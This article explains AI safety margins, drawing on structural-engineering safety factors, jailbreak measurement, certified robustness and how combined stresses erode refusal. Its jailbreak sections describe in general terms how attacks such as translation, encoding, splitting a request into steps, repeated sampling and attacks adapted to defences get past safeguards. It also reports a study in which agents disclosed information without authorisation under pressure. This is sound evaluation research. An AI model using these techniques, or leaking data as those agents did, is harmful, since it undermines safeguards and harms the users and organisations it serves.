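# How combined stresses erode safety margins in AI systems

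## What a safety margin is and what puts stress on it

A safety margin is the distance between the conditions a system works under and the conditions at which its safe behaviour fails. The idea comes from structural engineering, where the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor apparently introduced the factor of safety in 1729. AI researchers can apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may behave well in ordinary use but not in an unfamiliar language or late in a long task. A stress is any condition, intended or not, that moves a system towards its failure point. Real systems seldom meet one stress at a time, so the margin that remains depends heavily on how stresses combine.

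### Load, capacity and the factor of safety

Engineers compare the load a structure carries with its capacity, the most it could carry before failing. If a cable holds 6 tonnes and would snap at 10, its factor of safety is capacity divided by load, 10/6 or about 1.67. Its margin is capacity minus load, or 4 tonnes. Some textbooks instead divide that difference by the load, which gives 0.67, so any quoted margin needs a definition.

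US airworthiness rules make the ratio a requirement. eCFR's *Structural Loads* defines the limit load as the maximum load expected in service and multiplies it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The figure of 1.5 came partly from the properties of the usual aircraft aluminium around 1932, which broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to deform permanently, and from the fact that parts of successful aeroplanes were not deforming. *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety* equates the factor alone to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Passenger aircraft also depend on conservative choices at every other stage of design.

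An aeroplane has many safety margins, and each one applies to one load condition, one location on a part and one mode of failure, as Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains. A wing spar can have a large margin against bending and a very small one against twisting.

The rules also require designers to calculate loads "at all critical combinations of parameters", and a worked example in Elishakoff's *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (2001) shows why. A hollow column three metres long is under 100 kilonewtons of compression and a bending moment of 2 kilonewton-metres. If only the bending grows, it can reach 3.37 times its present value before the material yields. If only the compression grows, it can reach 2.52 times its present value, but if both grow together, they can reach only 1.85 times theirs.

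Part of that drop occurs because two growing loads are using up the same capacity. The rest occurs because compression bows the column, which magnifies the bending moment, so the stress in the material rises faster than the loads. Dividing the material's strength by its present stress would therefore give the wrong safety factor.

### Margins as probabilities

Loads and capacities vary. One cable is a little weaker than the next, and the wind gusts. Elishakoff accordingly treats both as random quantities and defines the safety margin as the difference between them, which is itself random. Failure is the event that the difference falls to zero or below. The reliability index, usually written β, measures how far the average margin lies from that point, in units of its own spread:

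β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

If the cable has a mean capacity of 10 and a mean load of 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, the index β is 4/√2, or 2.83. The chance of failure is then about 0.23%, assuming capacity and load are independent and normally distributed. A rule of thumb in *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) approximates the failure probability as 10^−β for β between 1 and 4. This gives 0.15% for the cable, which is good enough for a first impression.

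If both standard deviations double and the averages stay the same, the factor of safety is still 1.67, but the index falls to 1.41 and the chance of failure rises to about 8%. Elishakoff gives an example with the same factor, where mean strength is 100,000 kilopascals and mean stress is 60,000, but the curves and spreads are different and the failure probability is about 5%. So we can infer rather little about risk from a ratio of averages until we have measured the scatter.

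Vrouwenvelder points out that practically every statement about a structure's reliability is meaningless unless it specifies a period. A bridge is exposed to more storms over fifty years than over one, which gives the load more chances to exceed the bridge's capacity. Its steel also corrodes and fatigues over that time, which lowers the capacity.

### Load and capacity in an AI model

For an AI model, the load is the stress a situation puts on it, which includes how unfamiliar the input is and how hard someone is pushing for a bad answer. The capacity is the most stress the model can take and still behave safely. Failure is a harmful output or action, such as instructions for a bomb or a payment that nobody approved. Like the wing spar, a model can have a wide margin against one kind of failure and a thin one against another.

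Most of a chatbot's capacity to resist harmful requests comes from refusal training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which does not reliably teach it to refuse such requests. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and developers adjust it towards the highly rated ones. When a request is harmful, the highly rated output is a refusal.

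Many developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

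Unlike a beam's capacity, this kind comes from a mechanism that nobody designed. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts traditional safety mechanisms, which designers often build so that a partial failure ends in denial, with refusal in language models, which takes whatever form training produces. The paper classes the usual result as "fail-open", meaning that the model complies when part of the refusal mechanism fails. A lift brake that clamps when the cable breaks, by contrast, fails closed.

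*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds two difficulties. Engineers cannot trace cause and effect through the inner workings of a large neural network, and many companies build on a model that its supplier may update after the safety assessment.

The reliability index is the hardest of these ideas to apply to AI systems. There is no agreed unit of stress for a conversation, so "capacity 10, load 6" has no direct counterpart. The assumption that load and capacity are independent is also doubtful. Elishakoff considers a structure in which load and strength rise together because stiffer members draw more of the load, and this correlation narrows the spread of the margin. An attacker does the reverse, searching for the points where capacity is lowest and directing the load there, so a formula for random loads such as wind gusts is of little help.

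The vocabulary is still useful. Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers still need safety factors for dangers to which they cannot assign a meaningful probability. Many AI failures seem to be of this kind. One can ask how much more stress a model would take before it fails, and whether a change has brought that point nearer, without claiming to know the precise odds.

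### The margin of a model and the margin of a system

People usually use a model as part of a product, and the two have different safety margins. The model's margin depends on whether it declines a harmful request, while the product's margin depends on whether a filter, a missing permission or a person prevents the harm when the model doesn't decline.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards in ChatGPT. The company trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to direct people in distress towards help. Classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort text into categories, automatically block responses that go against this training. When the system detects a user planning to hurt someone else, it routes the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account. Other products add a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what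 the model can affect. Engineers call this layering of independent safeguards defence-in-depth.

If a model complies with 1 in 100 harmful requests and a filter usually catches 9 in 10, then 1 in 1,000 should get through both. This holds only if the filter works as well as usual on the requests that the model complies with.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) takes the argument for system-level safety to its extreme. It proposes treating the model's output as inherently unsafe and enforcing safety with a layer of fixed rules around the model, instead of trying to train the danger out of it. This seems right for actions that a rule can describe, such as deleting a file or sending money, but much weaker for words. No fixed rule separates a good answer to a suicidal person from a bad one, and a classifier's judgement can be wrong. OpenAI reported that content had slipped past its blocks, usually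 because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. Sandboxes are also limited, because some jobs require the system to act in the outside world. A wide system margin is worth having, but the model's own margin still matters.

### Four kinds of stress

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs that developers trained or tested a system on and those it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending harm, such as when someone writes in Swahili to a chatbot trained mostly in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which harmful behaviour by chatbots was more common in languages with little training data, many of them from the Global South.

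**Adversarial inputs** come from someone trying to make the system fail. SecurityWeek reports an example from NIST, the US standards agency, in which confusing lane markings mislead a self-driving car. With chatbots, the usual form is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. It might put the request in Morse code or split it into steps that each look innocent.

Researchers commonly score such attacks by attack success rate. In its plainest form this is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the harmful output or action. Many benchmarks count requests instead, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out:

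attack success rate = requests on which at least one attempt succeeded / requests tested

When an attack counts as successful if at least one attempt works, its success rate depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give a chance of about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better.

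Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test with no attack. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. It complied with none of them on the ordinary run. When they sent each request 100 times at the software's default randomness setting, a judging model counted half the requests as successes. That 50% may be too high, because some of the answers were incoherent and picking from 100 answers gives the judge more chances to err, but a single refusal is still weak evidence of a wide safety margin.

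The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers from one of the three target models, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is perhaps a failure to refuse but hardly a harmful output.

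The requests used in a test can also be flawed. An earlier evaluation reported a success rate above 80% for prompts about political activities, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that many of these prompts were not harmful. An attack success rate can be interpreted only if the requests, the number of attempts and the judge are known.

**Tools** are functions that a model can call to act or fetch information, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment. An agent is a model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools and reading their results. An assistant that helps with household bills but has no tools can at worst give bad advice, which the user may ignore. If it has access to the bank account, it moves money when it makes the same mistake.

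Tools make failures more harmful, and there is evidence that failures also become more frequent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models are as chatbots. If so, we can't assume that a safety margin measured in a chat window also holds for the agent.

**Long or pressured tasks** are the fourth stress. The pressure may come from a deadline or from a user who keeps pushing after a refusal. Length alone can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answthat the safeguards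 should have prevented.

OpenAI has worked on this since. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for risk that emerges gradually.

Time affects agents that run for hours or days in the same two ways it affects a bridge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, much as a bridge that stands for longer goes through more storms. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is closer to fatigue. Unlike fatigue in steel, this problem was at least partly repairable. After the company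 trained a model specifically to remember its instructions, the model stayed within bounds for longer.

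## How the safety margin of an AI model is measured

Developers usually report a model's safety as a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that it declines. This rate is easy to collect, but it measures failures at only one level of stress, while a safety margin is how much more stress the model can take before its safeguards fail. Two models can have the same refusal rate even though one would fail under slightly more stress and the other would withstand much more.

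### Why a refusal rate is not a margin

Two models can each refuse 99% of the plainly worded harmful requests in a test and still differ in how they respond to rewording. One might keep refusing however the user reworded the requests, while the other might comply with most of them after a small change in spelling.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports that three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, leaned towards refusal on 49, 49 and 50 of 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The researchers then made up to 200 automated attempts to get each model to comply with each of 200 requests. At least one attempt succeeded on 8% of the requests for Qwen, 35% for Mistral and 37% for Llama. Changing the model that judged success could move such figures by up to 18 percentage points, which is less than the difference between Qwen and either of the other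 two.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of a model's refusal rate. If a model refuses 99 of 100 requests, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94.6% to 99.97%. A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses nearly everything. When Li and colleagues retrained Gemma-3-4B on altered versions of harmful requests, attack success fell from 14% to 1.5%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 6% to 67%. For agents, researchers can count attempted violations, which are forbidden actions that a model tries to take, whether or not something blocks them. That count is also taken at one level of stress.

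Researchers have tried measuring a model's safety margin, its distance from failure, by how far the input has to change, how strongly the output tends towards refusal, and how much work an attacker has to do. On any of these scales, they can raise the stress step by step until the model fails.

### Distance in the input

The first scale comes from image recognition. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. A certified radius is a distance within which no change to the picture alters the classifier's answer.

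Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to compute one for large networks. Make many copies of the picture, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let the classifier label each copy. The most common label becomes the answer. If there are only two labels and the winner comes up with probability at least p, the certified radius is

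R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of that size could shift one pixel by 163 of its 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each. With more labels, the formula becomes half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ for the winner and Φ⁻¹ for the runner-up.

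The proof uses the most fragile classifier that could still have labelled 90% of the noisy copies the same way. This classifier has a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance d towards that boundary lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals R.

Φ⁻¹(p) is also the reliability index β of a structure that survives with probability p, so the radius is β multiplied by the size of the noise. β alone was of little use against an attacker, who doesn't act at random as the wind does. The radius is guaranteed against an attacker even though the noise is random, because the proof assumes the worst possible direction.

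The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, though, not to the original classifier's answer on the clean picture. Adding more noise can widen the radius but reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and for only 12% at a radius of 3. A certificate is also a lower bound, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that such bounds are often well below a classifier's real robustness.

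Text causes trouble at the first step. It consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to the word "bomb". Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, instead count changed words as the distance. They make the noisy copies by hiding words at random and filling the blanks with similar ones. If a sentence has n words, each copy keeps s of them and an attacker changes d, the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

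Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, and on the most cautious assumption about the filled-in words, the majority answer is safe as long as p − Δ is above 0.5.

For a 20-word sentence with four words kept and p = 0.9, Δ is 0.20 after one change, 0.37 after two and 0.51 after three, so the certified radius is two words. If each copy keeps ten words instead, a single change brings Δ to 0.5 and there is no certificate. The method therefore needs a model that can reliably classify a 20-word sentence from four of its words, which is difficult.

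Even a valid radius of two words is a poor measure of a chatbot's safety margin, because an attacker can rewrite the whole request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a paraphrase may be many edits away from the original and mean the same thing. A single edit, such as adding "not", can also change the meaning. Researchers can instead measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Embeddings vary continuously, but in a toy text classifier described in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the certified radius was smaller than the effect of a typical typing error.

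The certified results for language models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore modest. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) certified the answers of mixture-of-experts models against changed tokens in two text-classification tasks. These models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. On one dataset, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates from earlier methods, and the new method reduced this to zero. The paper attributes the broken certificates to routing, because a small change to the input can send it through different sub-networks. That explanation is puzzling, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, regardless of its internal structure. Perhaps the attacks targeted the model itself, while the certificates covered only the majority vote.

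Certificates against jailbreaks are less reliable. A defence called SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters has changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this assumption rarely holds, because the attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper offers a probabilistic guarantee instead.

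*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figure, with 73.5% of test cases certified against any five token changes. This figure should not count, because the paper's theorem requires a smaller majority than its proof does. Under the condition in the proof, a system that keeps 70% of the words, as the paper's does, cannot certify even one change.

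Some researchers aim for weaker guarantees. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies prompts against ordinary changes of format and wording rather than attacks, allowing a failure ratio of 10%. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on altered versions of the certified prompts, but models without extra treatment could be certified only to a limited extent. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) puts an upper limit on the probability that a model answers outside its intended subject, which is useful for a tax assistant but doesn't guarantee that its answers are harmless. Computation is another obstacle. Smoothing takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which calls this impractical for large models that handle both images and text.

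### Distance in the output

Measuring the model's response avoids the question of how far apart two sentences are. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The logit gap compares two groups of tokens at the first position of the answer:

logit gap = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

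The refusal tokens include "Sorry" and "cannot", and the compliance tokens include "Sure" and "Here". A positive gap indicates refusal. The scale is logarithmic. At the usual randomness setting, a gap of 2 makes the leading refusal token about 7 times as likely as the leading compliance token, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

Li and Liu (2025) introduced the measure in *Logit-Gap Steering* and compared three small models before and after the training that teaches them to refuse. The gap was wider after training for 97.5% to 99.8% of the 520 harmful requests tested, and the median gap for Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.8 to 12.7. The first token was a natural place to measure the gap because 92% to 99% of the trained models' answers opened with a refusal token.

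Li and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts if a model will refuse, using 100 harmful requests with each of four models. They scored the prediction by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The gap scored 0.84 over the four models together, and between 0.66 and 0.98 for each model separately. The models refused none of the requests with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20.

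The gap is a good predictor for some models but a rather weak one for others, partly because it covers only the first token. The researchers altered requests until the gap turned negative, and a judging model found harmful content in 48% of the 167 answers they examined. In the other 52%, the tested model began as if to comply but produced nothing harmful.

Li and Liu warn against comparing gap sizes between models, because they depend partly on how each model splits text into tokens. Among the three models with nearly identical refusal counts, Llama had the widest average gap, at 15.7, against 13.6 for Qwen and 9.0 for Mistral. Ranking the three by gap would make Llama look safest, but it failed most often within 200 attempts.

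A gap of 15.7 means odds of more than six million to one against a compliant first token, but only for one exact wording of the request. These odds are compatible with a 37% failure rate because the attempts changed the wording, which also changed the gap. The gap measures how firmly a model refuses a particular wording, and how quickly stress erodes that firmness must be measured separately.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow the balance through the rest of the answer. Their Logit-Margin Score at step t is

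S(t) = average score of compliance tokens − average score of refusal tokens

with each average taken over the ten highest-scoring tokens from a fixed list. The sign is the opposite of the logit gap's, so a positive score means that compliance is ahead. The score before the first token shows which way the prompt has pushed the model, and later scores show whether refusal catches up.

In a test of 720 attacks, using three methods on four open models, the score began on the side of compliance but averaged out on the side of refusal in 40% of the failed attacks and only 8% of the successful ones. The average score over the first five tokens predicted success with a ROC-AUC of 0.77. This is only slightly better than the 0.75 from a keyword check for refusals, but five tokens is early enough to interrupt the answer.

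Tracking also distinguishes failures that an attack success rate counts as the same. One attack succeeded 55% of the time against Llama and 58% against Qwen. After Park and colleagues calibrated the scores for each model, the scores for successful attacks followed clearly different paths in the two models. A defence that checks for late refusals might therefore help one model more than the other.

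The score responds to a request's format as well as its harmfulness. A rule that stopped any answer in which refusal did not outscore compliance within five tokens cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1%. It stopped no plainly worded harmless requests, but it did stop 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks. For one attack on Qwen, the score was close to chance. The word lists are in English. The method also needs scores for all the listed tokens, but commercial services usually provide only the top few, if they provide any.

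When a model reasons before it answers, its first token is part of the reasoning. A measure based on the first token would probably have to be taken at the start of the answer instead.

### Effort

The third scale is how much work an attacker has to do, measured most simply in attempts. If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 63% after 100 attempts.

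Real curves seldom follow this formula, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. If 2% of requests succeed half the time and the rest never do, the average chance per attempt is again 1%, but the success rate after 100 attempts is 2%, and further attempts won't raise it.

Li and colleagues' results for Qwen-3-4B show the effect. They used 200 harmful requests and counted a success whenever the answer contained no stock refusal, which is a lenient test. The right-hand column shows what the formula gives when applied to the success rate for a single attempt.

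| Attempts per request | Observed success | Success if every request were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 30.7% | 96.9% |
| 200 | 34.1% | over 99.9% |

The easy requests succeeded early, and most of the others never did. A curve that flattens like this suggests that the model's margin is thin only for some requests, while one that keeps climbing suggests that it is thin for all of them. Testing each request only once can easily miss the second problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt would probably pass a test of 200 requests, each tried once, without a failure, yet 63% of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts each.

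Attempts that resemble one another also add less than the formula predicts. Li and Liu compared three sets of eight attempts. In each set, a single attempt succeeded about 31% of the time, so eight independent attempts should have produced at least one success 95% of the time. The sets actually reached 54%, 65% and 77%. The 77% set was the one whose attempts tended to fail on different requests.

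An attack's success rate within a fixed number of attempts does not show how many attempts it needed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but a test with a limit of ten attempts gives a success rate of 100% for both. Counting attempts also ignores the resources each one uses, which can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the method.

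A compute-aware evaluation measures an attack in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, instead of attempts. Running a model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion to produce 250 tokens. The evaluators add up all the operations an attack uses and plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used. One useful summary is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded. If the attack doesn't reach half within its limit, they record the amount as infinite.

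They applied this measure to Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published versions from several stages of training. Under the attack method that needed the least computation of the three tested, the base version, before fine-tuning, reached 50% risk after 9.2 trillion operations. Fine-tuning on example answers raised this to 52.4 trillion. Training on people's preferences between answers then lowered it to 40.9 trillion, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered it to 25.7 trillion. The two later stages apparently removed about 60% of the margin that fine-tuning had added.

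A second comparison shows that a safety margin applies to one mode of failure. With the method that needed the least computation, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took slightly more computation to break than the ordinary version, 24.5 trillion operations against 21.2 trillion. With the method that needed the most, the safety-trained version reached 50% risk within ten steps, while the ordinary version did not. The computation needed to break the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

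Some of the differences, however, come from measuring the margin in computation. The computation needed to reach 50% risk with the most compute-intensive method rose twentyfold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. But the largest has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation. Only a small part of the increase can come from the model being harder to persuade. With the least compute-intensive method, the computation needed rose less than threefold, and the largest model still failed on 94% of requests.

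The absolute running times are also short. Going by the paper's figures, the slowest method took one to three minutes per request on a single graphics card, which would deter hardly anyone. These were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the times about the largest commercial systems.

### Attackers who adapt

Researchers who measure a safety margin by attacking a model may overestimate it, because a better attack than the ones they tried may exist. The measured distance to failure is therefore an upper bound on the true distance. Croce and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, which look more robust than they are when tested with weak attacks, or with strong attacks that have badly chosen settings.

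Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others, who tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and got past them with success rates above 90%. The failure rates reported from the defences' original tests were near zero. None of the attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* is tailored to a defence in this way, so the costs it reports are also upper bounds.

In principle, a certificate gives a lower bound on the safety margin and the best known attack gives an upper bound, so the true margin lies between them. This range is too wide to be of much use for text, where certificates cover only a few changed words.

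Ehghaghi and colleagues reply with an idea from computer security, the work factor, which is the effort needed to break a system. Security engineers ask whether a break is feasible for a realistic attacker and whether it would take more effort than the result is worth. They rarely show that a break is impossible. On this view, a defender doesn't need to know the exact margin, only that it exceeds the effort likely attackers will make.

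This reply seems fair but limited. An upper bound is also enough to judge a model unsafe, since a system that fails after ten easy attempts has a thin margin whatever else attackers discover. The objection is weaker for stresses that nobody applies deliberately, such as an unfamiliar language, because a representative sample can give an ordinary estimate of the margin.

The reply is weaker when attackers can reuse each other's work. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a model with half a billion parameters and tried them on one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests with a fraction of the usual effort, and then the success rate levelled off. The first attacker may have to put in the full work factor, but once the method is public, the next attacker only has to copy it.

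## How the effects of several stresses add up

Testing one stress at a time doesn't show what two will do together. If an unfamiliar language lowers a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points and an odd phrasing lowers it by 20, the two together might lower it by 30, by 20 or by 60. Some researchers claim that combined stresses do more harm than their separate effects would predict. Checking that claim requires calculating the expected combined effect. There are at least three reasonable ways to do this, and the same result can be worse than expected under one but not under another.

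### Three predictions for two stresses

Suppose a model responds safely to 90% of a set of harmful requests without stress, 80% under stress A, and 60% under stress B.

The additive prediction subtracts both losses in percentage points. Stress A lowers the share of requests on which the model is safe by 10 points and stress B lowers it by 30, so under both the share should fall from 90% to 50%.

The multiplicative prediction treats each loss as a proportion. The model keeps 8/9 of its safe responses under A and 6/9 under B, so under both it should keep 8/9 × 6/9, for a safe rate of 53%. This prediction is right if A and B cause failures independently.

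The log-odds prediction uses odds, the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one. A safe rate of 90% means odds of 9, 80% means 4 and 60% means 1.5. So A cuts the odds from 9 to 4, dividing them by 2.25, and B cuts them from 9 to 1.5, dividing them by 6. Dividing 9 by 2.25 and then by 6 leaves odds of about 0.67, or a safe rate of 40%. Statisticians call this prediction additive on the log-odds scale because dividing the odds subtracts from their logarithm.

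If p₀ is the safe rate without stress, and p_A and p_B are the rates under each stress alone, the predictions are:

- additive: p_A + p_B − p₀
- multiplicative: p_A × p_B / p₀
- log-odds: L(p_A) + L(p_B) − L(p₀), where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The interaction is the observed rate minus the predicted one. Two stresses amplify each other if the model is less safe than predicted, and they overlap if it is safer than predicted. Suppose the model in the example is safe on 45% of requests under both stresses. The interaction is then −5 points by the additive prediction, −8 by the multiplicative one and +5 by the log-odds one, so the same result counts as amplification under the first two predictions and as overlap under the third.

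The multiplicative prediction also depends on whether we multiply safe rates or failure rates. In the example, multiplying safe rates gives a safe rate of 53%, but multiplying failure rates gives 20% × 40% / 10%, or 80% failures, which is a safe rate of only 20%. The other two predictions are the same either way.

Percentage points are the natural unit for estimating how many more harmful answers a product will give. The log-odds scale is usually a better place to start when testing whether two stresses interact inside the model, because their combined effect can look amplified in percentage points even when each stress shifts the log-odds by the same amount with or without the other.

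### Testing every combination

All three predictions require the rate without stress as well as the rate under each stress alone. A factorial design tests every combination of an experiment's conditions. Two stresses, each present or absent, make a 2×2 design with four combinations. Three factors with three levels each make 27. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations, so testers studying many stresses have to choose which ones to run.

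An alternative that needs fewer tests is to fix a baseline and change one factor at a time, but a factor's measured effect can depend on the baseline. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes two such analyses of the same model in the same scenarios, one with a stricter baseline in which the environment immediately blocked misaligned tool calls. Some findings held in both, including that making the agent liable for its actions reduced misbehaviour, but the effects of some factors depended on the baseline. One-at-a-time tests can't separate this dependence from the effect itself.

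Factorial studies usually run the same prompts under every combination of stresses. Comparing each prompt's results across combinations removes much of the variation between easy and hard prompts. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

### How a hidden margin produces apparent compounding

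Imagine that a model has a hidden safety margin m, and that its probability of failing is

failure probability = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The margin starts at 6, and every stress takes away exactly 2.

| Stresses | Hidden margin | Failure rate | Increase from the last stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 0.25% | |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38.1 points |

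The third stress seems about 25 times as harmful as the first, even though both reduce the safety margin by the same amount. This is because losing that much margin barely changes the failure rate when the margin is wide but raises it sharply when the margin is thin.

For two stresses, adding their effects on the failure rate predicts about 3.3%, so the observed 11.9% looks like strong amplification. Multiplying failure rates predicts 13.1%, so the stresses seem to overlap a little. Adding their effects on the log-odds scale predicts exactly 11.9%, which implies no interaction. This prediction matches because the margin m is the log-odds of a safe response, so equal reductions in m are equal steps on that scale.

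The same model can also make stresses appear to overlap. If the margin starts at 1, the failure rate is 27% without stress, 73% with one stress and 95% with two. The additive prediction for two stresses is 119%, which is impossible, so the observed rate has to fall short of it. A robust AI system therefore tends to show amplification in percentage points, and a fragile one overlap, even if their stresses combine in the same way.

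In the hidden-margin model, stresses only use up a shared capacity. The hollow column also had a real interaction, because compression magnified the bending.

Combined stresses can be dangerous even when they don't amplify each other, provided they reduce the same safety margin. Someone who tested each stress alone would see failure rates below 2% and could be badly surprised by a 50% rate when the stresses are combined.

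There is some evidence that refusal works roughly like this. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted a hidden-margin model to 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of commercial model and settings, tested on 315 prompts in each of ten languages. In outline, the margin was the model's robustness minus the difficulty of the prompt and the difficulty of the language, and a curve like the one above turned it into a probability. On results held out from the fitting, the fitted model scored a ROC-AUC of 0.94, against 0.89 for the best alternative based on past rates. When a whole language was held out, it still scored 0.875, while alternatives that relied on rates for each language did no better than guessing. When a whole family of models was held out, however, a plain lookup of past rates by prompt and language did slightly better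 than the fitted model.

However, the fitted model wasn't purely additive, because it included an interaction term that adjusted for each prompt in each language. Without that term, its score fell to 0.888, slightly below the lookup's 0.896. A shared margin seems to explain much of the pattern, but particular pairings matter too.

Other data don't fit at all, because harm became less common when a third stress was added. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on six models under up to three bad influences: a supervisor who pressed for shortcuts, fellow agents who treated shortcuts as normal, and a memory that recorded resentment or earlier rule-breaking. The agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of runs with no bad influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. The drop from two to three was statistically significant for every pair of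 influences and for all three kinds of harm measured, and it appeared in five of the six models.

If each stress reduced safety by a fixed amount, adding a third could never make the agents safer. The paper suggests that once bad cues dominate, another may be redundant or create conflict rather than add pressure. Perhaps three such cues also make a situation look suspicious. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that the number of stresses poorly predicts their combined harm.

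### Hausa, English and the past tense

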